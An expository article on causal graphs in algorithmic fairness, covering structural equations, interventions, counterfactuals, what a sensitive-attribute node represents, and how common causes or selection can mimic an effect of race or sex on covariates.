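# Causal graphs for sensitive attributes: which arrows can be changed, and which fairness claims survive doubt about the attribute's effect on covariates

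## Causal graphs for decisions about people

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as a person's sex, a test score or a hiring decision, and an arrow runs from one node to another where the first may directly affect the second. Researchers on algorithmic fairness use these graphs to study decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a university place or a course of treatment, and whether a sensitive attribute influenced those decisions. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, whose influence people deserve to be protected from.

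Causal graphs help to explain gaps between groups. If a programme admits 40% of its male applicants and 30% of its female ones, we can't tell why from the percentages alone. The committee may treat women less favourably because of their sex. Sex may instead have affected the applicants' schooling, which is all the committee considers. Or the women in the pool may happen to be younger, and the committee prefers experience. Each explanation corresponds to a different set of arrows and suggests a different remedy.

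Analysts often don't know which arrows belong in the graph. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three procedures for inferring arrows from data on the same variables from the UCI Adult dataset, a standard set of records on people's incomes. Depending on the procedure, a pathway that matters for fairness could be present, absent or unresolved. A fairness claim that relies on particular arrows therefore depends on those arrows being correct, and some claims rely on fewer arrows than others.

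### The graph, one arrow at a time

*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a job-training programme with more applicants than places, an entrepreneurship programme for North American undergraduates with 335 applicants on file. The paper's four-variable graph fits most such admission decisions. S is the sensitive attribute, here the applicant's sex. X stands for the covariates, the other recorded characteristics that the committee may use: an average interview score, earlier entrepreneurial activity and the rank of the applicant's school. A is the action, 1 for admission and 0 for rejection. R is the outcome, here whether the person works in a startup soon afterwards.

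The committee reads the interview scores when deciding whom to admit, so an arrow runs from X to A. It also knows each applicant's sex and may use it, knowingly or not, which gives an arrow from S to A. Three more arrows run into R. Training may help people get into a startup (A → R). Somebody who has already founded a company is more likely to work in a startup next year, with or without the programme (X → R). Sex may also matter after admission (S → R). Bian and colleagues mention that transport, caregiving and unstable finances can stop some participants from finishing a course or benefiting from it as much as others do.

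Bian and colleagues draw the sixth line, from S to X, as dashed. Nobody has established whether growing up female affected an applicant's interview score or her chances of starting a business at nineteen. The programme can change only how S and X affect A.

A graph is acyclic if following its arrows never leads back to the starting point. Here the order of events ensures this, since next year's job cannot affect last year's interview.

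The dashed arrow from S to X could be misread, because conventions differ. In *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022), an arrow means that one variable may influence another, and a missing arrow assumes that it does not. A solid arrow from S to X would therefore already allow for no effect, and leaving it out would be the stronger assumption. The dashes here mark two possible graphs, one with the arrow and one without. *Causal Fairness Analysis* also uses dashes, but on two-headed arrows, which mean that two variables share an unrecorded cause.

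### Structural equations and the three factors

An arrow carries no information about the size or form of an effect. For that the analyst needs structural equations, one per variable, each of which computes the variable from the nodes that point to it and from a background factor U:

S := f_S(U_S)
X := f_X(S, U_X)
A := f_A(S, X, U_A)
R := f_R(S, X, A, U_R)

The sign := means "takes the value of", as in a computer program. The background factors cover everything outside the graph, such as talent, a bad night before the interview or the committee's mood. If they are independent of one another, the four variables have no hidden common causes. If S has no effect on X, f_X does not depend on its first argument.

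In Bian and colleagues' simulation, equal decisions can lead to quite unequal results. S equals 1 for 35% of people, and the two covariates are X₁ = 0.45·S + ε₁ and X₂ = 0.85·S + ε₂, where the ε terms are random noise. The probability of A = 1 is expit(−0.5 + S + X₁ − X₂), where expit(t) = eᵗ/(1 + eᵗ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The action adds 1 − 0.8·S − 0.5·X₁ − 0.5·X₂ to the outcome R. So for two people with X₁ = X₂ = 0, the same action adds 1 to the outcome of the person with S = 0 but only 0.2 to that of the person with S = 1.

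Together the equations fix how often each combination of values occurs, and that joint probability splits into three factors:

p(s, x, a, r) = p(s, x) · π(a | s, x) · p(r | s, x, a)

The factor p(s, x) describes how many men and women apply, and with what scores. The factor π(a | s, x) is the policy, which gives the probability of each action for a person with attribute s and covariates x. The factor p(r | s, x, a) describes what happens to that person after the decision. A new admissions rule replaces π and leaves the other two factors unchanged.

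The term p(s, x) is left as a joint distribution. If women in the pool have higher scores, for example, p(s, x) is the same whether sex caused the difference or is only correlated with it. We can therefore compute the average outcome under a new policy without deciding what the dashed line represents, as long as A and R have no hidden common cause.

### Observing a value and setting it

Observing A = 1 selects the people the committee admitted, whereas setting A = 1, written do(A = 1), means admitting everybody. Suppose half the applicants have a high interview score and half a low one, and the committee admits 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers. After training, 70% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers find work. High scorers make up 80% of those admitted, so 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62% of those admitted find work. If the committee admitted everybody, 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30%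 = 50% would find work.

Setting A replaces the right-hand side of A's equation with a constant. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) describes this on the graph as removing every arrow into A. The arrows out of A stay.

The same goes for S. Observing S = s means looking at the members of one group as they are, while setting S = s means imagining a population in which everybody has that value and recomputing whatever S affects. In the four-variable graph, nothing points into S, so the two operations give the same probabilities. The probabilities differ once S shares a cause with something else, as a toy model in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows. Half of a population exercises, and none of those people are overweight or have heart disease. Among the rest, each condition affects one person in three,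 independently of the other. A third of the overweight people have heart disease, because only people who don't exercise are overweight. If everybody were made overweight, the rate of heart disease would still be one in six, the same as before.

For a sensitive attribute the analogue might be a region whose history accounts both for the racial make-up of its applicants and for the quality of its schools. Knowing an applicant's race is then informative about her school, yet setting her race to another value would leave the school as it is. (Whether "setting" race or sex means anything at all depends on what exactly the node stands for. Nobody can run a randomised trial on it, as Kilbertus and colleagues note.)

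### Counterfactuals: the same person with another value of S

A counterfactual concerns a particular person about whom the analyst already knows something. An example is what an applicant's score would have been if she had been a man. To compute it, the analyst infers the background factors that fit her record, changes S, and runs the equations again with those factors held at their inferred values. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) notes that in acyclic models, variables that are not descendants of the altered one stay as they were.

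Bian and colleagues' example is Nancy, who scores 59 on a test and would have scored 50 as a man. To get such a number they assume that each covariate is a group average plus a personal remainder, which leads to

X(s′) = θ(s′) + x − θ(s)

where θ(s) is the average in group s. If women average 65 and men 56, say, Nancy is 6 points below the women's average. That −6 is her background factor. Add it to the men's average and the result is 50.

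In this model, a counterfactual change to S also changes the covariates, because S affects them. For example, the action has a probability of 50% for a person in the simulation with S = 0, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0.5. Changing only the entry for S, like replacing "female" with "male" on a form, raises the probability to 73%. But the counterfactual person has X₁ = 1.45 and X₂ = 1.35, so the correct probability is 65%.

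The dashed line matters here because the formula treats the whole difference between the group averages as an effect of S. If there is no arrow from S to X and the difference comes from a shared cause, Nancy would also have scored 59 as a man. Fairness criteria that compare Nancy with her male counterpart therefore depend on whether that arrow exists.

### Direct, indirect and spurious paths

A difference between groups can arise along three kinds of path. A direct path goes straight from S to the result. An indirect path passes through variables that S affects. A spurious path runs through a common cause of S and the result, which makes the two correlated even if S has no effect on the result. The four-variable graph has no spurious paths, so showing them requires adding a common cause Z, such as region.

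| Kind of path | From S to the decision | From S to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | S → A | S → R |
| Indirect | S → X → A | S → A → R; S → X → R; S → X → A → R |
| Spurious | S ← Z → A; S ← Z → X → A | S ← Z → R; S ← Z → X → R; S ← Z → A → R; S ← Z → X → A → R |

Plečko and Bareinboim apply the scheme to COMPAS, a risk score used in the courts of Broward County, Florida. COMPAS classified non-white people as high-risk nine percentage points more often than white people. Race may affect the score directly, or indirectly through the number of earlier offences on file. Race may also be correlated with age in that population, and age with the score, which would produce a spurious association between race and the score.

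The size of a gap between groups doesn't show which causal path produced it. Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate this with two invented models of university admissions. In the first, 70% of men and 50% of women choose science, and science applicants have an 80% chance of admission, compared with 10% for other applicants; the university ignores sex. In the second, the university ignores department and adds 14 percentage points to the chance of admission for men. Both models produce a 14-point gap. A breakdown by department would distinguish them, because the gap within each department is zero in the first model and 14 points in the second. That check becomes unreliable when an unrecorded cause affects both department choice and admission.

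### When one variable carries no news about another

The breakdown by department relies on conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them doesn't help predict the other. Most of the conditional independences that a graph implies come from three small patterns.

In a chain S → X → A with no direct arrow from S to A, S and A are independent given X. If the committee looks only at interview scores, an applicant's sex doesn't help predict her admission once her score is known. Two effects of a common cause are likewise independent given that cause. In the textbook's population, where exercise is the common cause, weight doesn't help predict heart disease among people who don't exercise.

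Adjusting for a common effect can create an association instead of removing one. Suppose men and women apply with the same spread of scores, but the committee demands higher scores from women. The admitted women will then have higher scores on average than the admitted men. S and X are independent among applicants but associated among those admitted, because both have arrows into A. A is called a collider, and *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) explains that adjusting for a collider can introduce bias by opening a non-causal path. Adjusting for a descendant of the collider can do the same. A study of only the programme's graduates is exposed to this bias.

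### Identified, testable, undecidable

A quantity is identified if the analyst can compute it from the distribution of the observed data, given the assumed graph. The 50% above is an example. If A and R have no hidden common cause, the average outcome of admitting everybody is the sum over all s and x of p(s, x) times the average outcome of admitted people with those values, and the programme's files contain everything in that formula. If the interviewers respond to charm, which nobody records and which also helps people into startups, the formula no longer gives that average, and more files would not fix the problem. Counterfactuals are harder to identify. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a theorem that observational data alone almost never suffice to recover them, which is why Bian and colleagues need their extra assumption about averages and remainders. The analyst does not always need the full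 graph, because some effects of interventions are identified even when the direction of certain arrows is unknown. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) builds on this result.

A claim is testable if it rules out some distributions of the observed data, so that data could refute it. "Sex has no direct effect on admission" is testable when there are no hidden common causes, because it implies that men and women with the same X have equal admission rates. The complete four-variable graph, including the dashed arrow, is not testable. It has an arrow between every pair of nodes, so it implies no independence and fits any data.

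A claim is undecidable if the data are compatible with both its truth and its falsehood. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) shows how a testable claim can be undecidable. Let sex S and a covariate X each be 0 or 1, and suppose the committee tosses a fair coin for each applicant, then reverses the result whenever exactly one of S and X equals 1. The admission rate is one half for both sexes at every value of X, so the test finds no difference. Yet sex affects every decision, because changing an applicant's S while keeping X and the coin toss fixed reverses the outcome. The claim that sex has no direct effect is therefore undecidable when the rates are equal, although a difference in rates would have refuted it.

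Many methods for learning graphs rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, the condition that independences in the data come from missing arrows and never from effects that happen to cancel. Under that assumption, equal admission rates would count as evidence that the arrow is absent. Kilbertus and colleagues don't think the assumption is safe here, since the designer of a prediction rule may deliberately tune one path to offset another. They also prove that, even when the acceptable intermediate variables are already marked, no criterion based on the joint distribution alone can determine in general whether S influences an optimal prediction by some other route.

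## Choosing what the sensitive-attribute node stands for

In the graph of the training programme, the arrows from S to A and from S to R depend on different things, which makes it awkward to draw both from one node. The arrow to A requires only that the committee believes an applicant is a woman. The arrow to R represents things like caregiving, which come from living as a woman, whatever the committee believes. If the committee misread a woman's file and took her for a man, it would treat her as a man, but she would still have the caregiving to do.

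Before drawing any arrows, an analyst has to decide what the sensitive-attribute node S stands for. Researchers have used it for a trait a person has from birth, for that trait as a decision-maker perceives it, for a signal of it such as a name on a CV, and for a social category together with the neighbourhoods, schools or accents that tend to go with it. The choice determines which covariates S could affect and what a finding of "no effect" would mean.

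### Whether an attribute can be a cause

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland defended the rule "no causation without manipulation", under which only something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment counts as a cause. A drug or a place in a training program qualifies, but race and sex do not, because no experimenter can assign them. Holland (2003), in *Causation and Race*, applied the rule to regression studies that report a "race effect" and argued that reading such effects causally is a mistake.

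The rule is most persuasive when we try to spell out the counterfactual. Suppose we ask what a woman's test score would have been if she had been male from conception. She would have had a different childhood, and perhaps different friends and a different school, and it isn't clear which of these changes the question includes. Two analysts could therefore give different answers without disagreeing about any fact. Holland still saw a use for race in causal research, because researchers can use it to show that a real intervention works differently for different groups. In the simulation by Bian and colleagues, for example, the action helps one group more than the other, and we can make sense of that difference without imagining a change to S.

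Others find the rule too strict. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness through Causal Awareness*, agree with Marini and Singer's reply that causal explanations need both what happens to people and what they are. Judea Pearl, who introduced the do(·) operation, doesn't require that humans be able to carry it out. Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, cite his example of the moon, whose gravity causes the tides although nobody can move it. The comparison with race is limited, because we can use physics to predict the tides if the moon were lighter, but we have no such theory for predicting a person's life if they were of another race.

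A middle position takes the difficulty of manipulating an attribute as a sign that causal claims about it are ambiguous. Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, recommends replacing claims such as "race causes poverty" with claims about the specific economic and social mechanisms that disadvantage some racial groups. VanderWeele and Robinson proposed something similar in 2014. As Madras and colleagues summarise it, an analyst can interpret an estimated effect of race as the effect of intervening on changeable variables related to race, given certain assumptions about the graph. Suppose two groups' average wages differ by £10,000 a year, and equal schooling would reduce the gap to £4,000. The £6,000 reduction is then an effect of schooling, which a ministry could act on. The remaining £4,000 might come from employers' prejudice or from anything else that still differs, so this approach is better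 at finding ways to reduce a gap than at showing that a particular employer discriminated.

### From the trait to somebody's perception of it

For questions about a particular employer or court, Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, defined the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of the attribute rather than the attribute itself. Nobody can change a defendant's race, but a different name or photograph could change what a juror believes it to be. A perception also begins at a particular moment, usually long after the person's birth, so we can say what came before it.

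This works only if there is a definite decision-maker. *Causation and Manipulation, V*, a post on a Harvard blog, gives the examples of the jury in a death-penalty case and a firm facing a discrimination suit. "The public" doesn't qualify, because there is no single moment when it first perceives somebody's race.

A node that stands for perception captures only some of a sensitive attribute's effects. If an employer hires strictly by degree, and universities have kept women out, changing the employer's perception of an applicant's sex does not change the hiring decision. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, regard this narrowness as an advantage in legal settings, because many anti-discrimination cases depend on whether one firm or official acted on race, not on who is to blame for everything that happened to the applicant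 before.

Experimenters can't set a perception directly, so they set a signal that they hope will produce it. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, sent employers CVs under names such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington. Rahmattalabi and Xiang point out that they could have found a different effect if they had varied the applicants' postcodes instead. According to *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, what makes a name or postcode a signal of race depends partly on sociological and normative judgements about discrimination.

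Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, distinguishes two ways to read such an experiment. S can be an exposure, meaning the name or stated race in the file, whether or not the reader notices it. S can also be a perception, meaning what the reader comes to believe about race, in which case the name is only a cue that may produce that belief.

### What comes before S and what comes after it

If S is a person's sex from conception, nearly every covariate comes after it, and adjusting for a covariate that S has affected can hide the discrimination the analyst is looking for. This error is called post-treatment bias. Rahmattalabi and Xiang give the example of interviewers who mark women down. If the final decision then depends only on the scores, men and women with equal scores have equal chances, so an analyst who compares them finds no discrimination. Leaving out every covariate that S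 might have affected doesn't help much, since little information remains.

A later S changes the picture, as the training programme's three covariates show.

| What S stands for | Covariates settled before S | Covariates S could affect | Earlier discrimination that the effect of S leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from conception | None | All three | None, but the effect mixes every source |
| Sex as the interviewer perceives it on meeting the applicant | School rank, earlier activity | Interview score | By schools and investors |
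| Sex as the committee perceives it on opening the finished file | All three | None | By schools, investors and interviewers |

In the last row there can be no arrow from S to X, because what the committee perceives in May can't alter an interview score from April. Women and men in the pool may still have different scores. Sex from birth affects what the committee perceives and may also affect the scores. If it does, it is a common cause of S and X, and the dashed line between them becomes part of a spurious path. Nancy's counterfactual score also depends on what S stands for. If S is the committee's perception, her counterfactual score is the same as her actual score, because mistaking her for a man doesn't change how she did in the test.

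The arrow from S to R also has to move. The committee's belief about Nancy's sex doesn't affect her caregiving, so the arrow should start at her sex from birth. The graph therefore needs separate nodes for her sex from birth and the committee's belief about her sex.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe the choice of timing as a trade-off. The later the perception, the more covariates an analyst can safely adjust for, and the more plausible it is that people with the same covariates are comparable. But the estimate then excludes any discrimination before that moment.

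### Arrests and charges

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) work this out for criminal cases in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*. A police officer encounters someone, forms an impression of the person's race and decides whether to make an arrest (M = 1 for an arrest). The officer then writes an incident report. A prosecutor learns the person's race from the report and decides whether to press charges. In the notation used here, S is race as the prosecutor perceives it, A is the charging decision, and X is everything else in the file, such as the criminal record and the officer's account. The report comes after the officer's perception of race but before the prosecutor's.

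The effect that Gaebler and colleagues want to measure is

E[A(b) − A(w) | M = 1]

where A(b) is the prosecutor's decision if the file describes the person as Black, A(w) is the decision if it describes the same person as white, and the average covers everyone the police arrested. We can picture an experimenter who swaps the words "Black" and "white" in reports on their way to the prosecutor's desk.

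Nobody needs to run that experiment if two conditions hold. Subset ignorability requires that, among arrested people with the same X, perceived race is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description. Overlap requires that every kind of case occurs with both Black and white arrestees. The effect then equals

Σₓ p(x | M = 1) · [E(A | b, x, M = 1) − E(A | w, x, M = 1)]

The analyst compares the charging rates of Black and white arrestees within each kind of case and averages the differences, giving more weight to more common kinds of case.

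Prejudiced arrests don't invalidate this formula. Arrest is a collider, so studying only arrested people can create an association between race and behaviour. But behaviour can affect the prosecutor's decision only through the file, so adjusting for everything in the file blocks that path.

Gaebler and colleagues checked this on simulated data, using 10,000 datasets for each of 25 combinations of officer and prosecutor bias. When the analyst had both the criminal record and the officer's report, the estimates centred on the true effect however biased the officers were. Without the report, the estimates were too low in every combination, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 30% of the time. In the simulated population, police saw fewer Black than white people dealing drugs, so an analyst without the reports missed this difference and underestimated the prosecutor's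 bias.

The paper then analyzes felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of 14,686 Black arrestees and 50% of 11,232 white ones. After adjustment for recorded case features, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for Black arrestees than for white ones, with a 95% interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. Men's rate was 2.5 points higher than women's (1.4 to 3.7).

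Prosecutors also see things that the dataset lacks, such as forensic evidence. Gaebler and colleagues calculate that a missing factor about as informative as the criminal record couldn't reverse either result, but one as informative as the list of alleged offences could reverse the result for race. In an extreme scenario, with a missing factor as informative as all the recorded features except the alleged offences, the effect of race could exceed 13 points. They conclude that race and gender have limited effects on charging in this county, but that conclusion depends on a judgement that no factor this important is missing.

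Such a study can't be used to judge whether the arrests were fair. Suppose police find the same small amount of drugs on 100 Black people and 100 white people, and arrest 60 of the Black people and 30 of the white people. The prosecutor charges half of each group, so the formula gives an effect of zero. Yet 30 Black people and only 15 white people face charges. If the groups are otherwise alike, the total effect of changing both the officer's and the prosecutor's perception of race is 15 percentage points. This effect can't be calculated from the prosecutor's files, because they contain nothing about the 110 people whom the police let go. If officers leave exculpatory details out of their reports on Black suspects, the study misses that too, because the formula treats the slanted reports as ordinary features of the case.

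The county's drug possession data show how much this can matter. Prosecutors charged 748 of 1,637 cases, at nearly identical rates for Black and white arrestees. But 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents.

Gaebler and colleagues were responding to Knox and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that police records can't support causal estimates of discrimination without implausible assumptions, such as unbiased arrests. Gaebler and colleagues' response works well for charging, where the officer and the prosecutor are different people who perceive race at different times. They admit it is harder to apply to police use of force, where a single officer often makes both decisions and the perception of race may have no chance to change between them.

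### Taking the attribute apart

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) instead treat race as a collection of elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, some of which people can change. A researcher can show decision-makers a single racial cue, or can study members of one racial group who differ in one changeable element. Either design respects Holland's rule because only one element varies, rather than race as a whole.

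Suk and Lyu formalize this idea for exam questions. About 27% more boys than girls correctly answered a 1980s SAT algebra question set in a basketball game. We can't change a girl's sex to see whether she would then get it right, but we could give her a short lesson on the rules of basketball. So Suk and Lyu replace S with a component of it, exposure to male-dominated sports, and ask how this exposure affects the answers of pupils with the same algebra ability.

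S needs a second component if the groups also differ in ability. A New York algebra exam in 2019 required pupils to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. For pupils still learning English, one component of S is their English vocabulary, which affects the answer directly. Another is how well they follow mathematics lessons in English, which affects the answer through their algebra ability. The method requires these components to be separable, meaning that vocabulary must not affect algebra ability and understanding the lessons must affect the answer only through ability. In a trial, researchers could vary the two independently by giving some pupils a vocabulary session and others lessons in their first language. Outside a trial, separability is a strong assumption, because a pupil who knows more English words probably also follows more of the lesson.

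Existing exam data contain no such trial, so Suk and Lyu assume that each component coincides exactly with group membership. For basketball, this means that every boy has high exposure and every girl has low exposure. They think this was probably true in the 1980s, though one girl on a school team would violate the assumption. Under their assumptions, the formula for the effect of basketball exposure is the same as the usual formula for the effect of sex, so only the interpretation of the estimate changes.

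The new interpretation can still be useful. Suk and Lyu applied the method to a mathematics test taken by 2,200 American adults, whom they divided into two groups by vocabulary score. They found an effect of vocabulary on two questions, which mention a "quarter mile" (p = 0.003) and a "dozen" (p = 0.012). Older methods also flagged both questions, but showed only that they worked differently for the two groups. Knowing that vocabulary is the problem is more useful to a test writer, who could, for example, replace "a dozen" with "12".

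### The objection to holding all else equal

Taking components out of a sensitive attribute one at a time makes sense only if each keeps its meaning on its own. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, deny that the components of race do. On their view, perceiving a person as Black brings expectations that affect how the perceiver interprets everything else in the file, rather than the perceiver registering a skin colour and then, separately, an address and an arrest record. The paper cites experiments in which people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black, and more likely to classify somebody as white if that person wore expensive-looking clothes.

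Their example is a pair of files, one for a Black arrestee and one for a white arrestee, that both record an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. A prosecutor would expect to find the Black arrestee there but would be surprised to find the white one, so giving the files the same location makes them differ in how unusual that location seems.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann direct the argument at Gaebler and colleagues in particular. If police arrest Black people more readily than white people, having no previous arrests is more impressive in a Black arrestee than in a white one. If prosecutors may fairly take that into account, a higher charging rate for white arrestees with the same record would not be evidence of discrimination against them, and equal rates would not prove that charging is fair. On this view, a study also cannot set aside discrimination at earlier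 stages, because that history is part of what a prosecutor perceives in perceiving race. Deciding which features to hold equal therefore means deciding which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend that decision.

I would separate the number from its label here, and the objection mostly concerns the label.

An experimenter could swap one word in a report, and the average change in charging is well defined whatever the word brings to the prosecutor's mind. But finding no difference in charging doesn't automatically mean there is no discrimination.

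### From "all else equal" to "within race"

Leavitt thinks both sides of this dispute wrongly assume that a causal effect of race requires holding all else equal. A person's racial category depends on actual or presumed descent, so a white person in Brownsville is unusual but still white. An experimenter can therefore pair either race with any combination of other traits, for example by comparing a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white arrestee on the wealthy Upper East Side. This comparison is still causal because it concerns how the same prosecutor would respond to one file or the other.

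Let aᵢ(s, x) be the response of decision-maker i to a file with race s and other traits x. Each effect in Leavitt's family averages differences of the form aᵢ(1, x) − aᵢ(0, x′), and the two extremes are

all else equal: the average over i of Σₓ ρ(x) · [aᵢ(1, x) − aᵢ(0, x)]

within race: the average over i of Σₓ q₁(x) · aᵢ(1, x) − Σₓ q₀(x) · aᵢ(0, x)

The all-else-equal effect compares files with identical traits and applies one set of weights, ρ, to both races. The within-race effect gives each race its own weights, q₁ and q₀, which can reflect how common the traits are in each group. Neither effect requires an arrow from race to the other traits, because the weights only describe which traits occur together and would be the same if a common cause produced that pattern.

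Mixed effects lie in between. In a study of police violence, a researcher might hold fixed whether a civilian openly carries a weapon, which can justify force, and let dress and neighbourhood vary by race. Some research on American health care similarly equalises patients' health but leaves differences in income as they are, on the grounds that only medical need and patients' own preferences justify different care. Defining the effect this way makes explicit the normative decision that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask for.

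Leavitt proves that an experiment can give a credible result without assigning race independently of the other traits, although experimenters usually assign it that way and many regard this as necessary. An unbiased estimate requires that every decision-maker has the same probability of receiving each file, that every combination of traits with some weight in the effect can occur, and that one file doesn't influence the response to another. A researcher can then reweight the average responses to each kind of file to get any effect in the family. Assigning race independently only determines which effect the researcher gets without reweighting, namely the all-else-equal effect.

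Leavitt's demonstration uses an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024), in which Hispanic adults in the US heard a campaign speech and rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidate was introduced either as Josh Martin, who was white, or as Josué Martínez, who was Latino. The speech was either entirely in English or included two sentences of Spanish, spoken in an American or a native accent. Leavitt based the weights on the accents of 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates for the US House of Representatives who ran Spanish-language advertisements between 2010 and 2018.

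| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Anglo candidates with this accent in real campaigns | 96% | 4% |
| Hispanic candidates with this accent in real campaigns | 17% | 83% |

With the accent held equal, the candidate's ethnicity makes almost no difference (the all-else-equal effect is −0.01, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.03). The within-race effect is 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15), which is the difference between the Hispanic candidate's average of 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 ≈ 0.60 and the Anglo candidate's average of 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 ≈ 0.50.

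So the same ratings show a preference for Hispanic candidates or no preference, depending on the weights. A voter who cared only about accents would produce the same 0.10. That counts as an ethnic preference only if speaking native Spanish is part of what being a Hispanic candidate means, and more ratings could not settle whether it is. Leavitt suggests that researchers either report several effects or choose one and defend the idea of race behind it.

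Both estimates leave out the English speeches, for which Zárate and colleagues had found that respondents preferred the Hispanic candidate even though the language was the same. The finding of no all-else-equal effect therefore applies only to candidates who use some Spanish.

Leavitt also analyses the experiment with S as the ethnicity that respondents perceived, which Zárate and colleagues had asked about. The name and label then serve as a cue, and the effect concerns only people whose perception of ethnicity the cue would change. To estimate it, Leavitt divides the cue's average effect on ratings by its average effect on perceived ethnicity. This works if the cue doesn't push anyone's perception away from the ethnicity it signals, if it affects ratings only through what people perceive about the candidate, and if it doesn't change other perceptions of the candidate among people whose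 perception of ethnicity stays the same.

With English speeches, the cue raised the share of respondents who perceived the candidate as Hispanic by 86 percentage points, and perceiving him as Hispanic raised his rating by 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20). With either Spanish accent, this effect was indistinguishable from zero. The accent also changed how respondents perceived the candidate. When Josh Martin spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% of respondents took him for Hispanic, compared with 8% when he spoke only English.

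On this reading the researcher can no longer choose the weights, because what changes along with perceived ethnicity depends on the respondents' own impressions. In a separate survey, people rated the name Josué as more foreign and somewhat more working-class than typically white names. The 0.14 may therefore include the effect of those impressions as well as that of perceiving the candidate as Hispanic.

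## Finding out whether the attribute affects the covariates

Once an analyst has decided what S stands for, it is a question of fact whether S affects X, the relation shown by the dashed line. This question is hardest to answer when S is race or sex from birth, and the first evidence is usually a difference between groups.

### Three mechanisms behind one gap

Suppose a college's applicants come in equal numbers from two racial groups, S = 0 and S = 1, and X = 1 means that an applicant took calculus at school. In the college's files,

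P(X = 1 | S = 0) = 0.6 and P(X = 1 | S = 1) = 0.4

One explanation is that S affects X. Perhaps teachers steer pupils from group 1 away from calculus, which lowers their chance of taking it from 60% to 40%.

A common cause can produce the same figures without any such effect. Let U = 1 for pupils who grew up in a region with well-funded schools. This applies to 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. Two in three pupils in that region take calculus, whatever their race, and one in three elsewhere. The averages are then

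group 0: 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6
group 1: 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.4

The gap may also come from the way people entered the data. Imagine a population of 400 in which race and calculus are unrelated, with 100 people in each of the four combinations. Perhaps the college recruits at maths contests in one group's neighbourhoods and at art schools in the other's. It attracts 60 of the 100 people in group 0 who took calculus and 60 of the 100 in group 1 who didn't, but only 40 from each of the other two combinations. Its files then contain 100 people from each group, and 60 of those in group 0 took calculus, compared with 40 in group 1. Being in the data is a collider because both S and X affect it, and anyone who analyses the files has already adjusted for it.

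All three mechanisms give the same proportions of the four combinations, so no analysis of S and X alone can distinguish them, however many applicants there are. They differ in what would happen if we could set S, and some fairness criteria give different results for them.

Selection of this kind is common. The UK Biobank health database invited 9,238,453 people, and 5.5% took part. Participants were more likely to be female and more educated than the population, according to *Studying the genetics of participation using footprints left on the ascertained genotypes*. Genetic data allow an unusually clean check on what such selection can do, because a person's sex and the genes on the non-sex chromosomes are settled independently at conception, so there should be no arrow between them. Yet Pirastu and colleagues found 158 places on the non-sex chromosomes where variants were associated with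 sex among 2.46 million customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe. They had earlier found that sex looked heritable in studies that people had to join actively rather than passively, according to *Assessing Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium in T2T-aligned 1000 genomes project*.

Even in this case, where biology rules out the arrow, researchers disagree about whether participation produced the association. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites a study that found no sex-specific genetic associations with joining the UK Biobank, and another that traced many of the apparent associations there to laboratory probes that had picked up the sex chromosomes by mistake. *Drivers of systemic male-female allele frequency divergence in humans* considers another possible cause, that some variants affect men's and women's survival differently.

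### An effect without a gap

The absence of a gap doesn't prove that the arrow is absent either. Suppose the two regions are as before, but a scheme for group 1 adds 20 percentage points to every member's chance of taking calculus. The chance rises to 13/15 in the well-funded region and 8/15 elsewhere. The group's average becomes 0.2 × 13/15 + 0.8 × 8/15 = 0.6, the same as in group 0, even though race affects every pupil in group 1.

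Selection can hide an effect in the same way. Suppose S lowers the chance of taking calculus from 60% to 40% in the population. Suppose also that the college's recruitment is reversed, so that it attracts 40% of the people with (S, X) equal to (0, 1) or (1, 0) and 60% of the others. Half of each group in the data will then have taken calculus.

| Mechanism | Share with X = 1 in the data (S = 0, S = 1) | Share with X = 1 if everybody had S = 0, or S = 1 |
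|---|---|---|
| S affects X | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| Common cause only | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
| Selection only | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
| Effect of S and opposite common cause | 60%, 60% | 50%, 70% |
| Effect of S and opposite selection | 50%, 50% | 60%, 40% |

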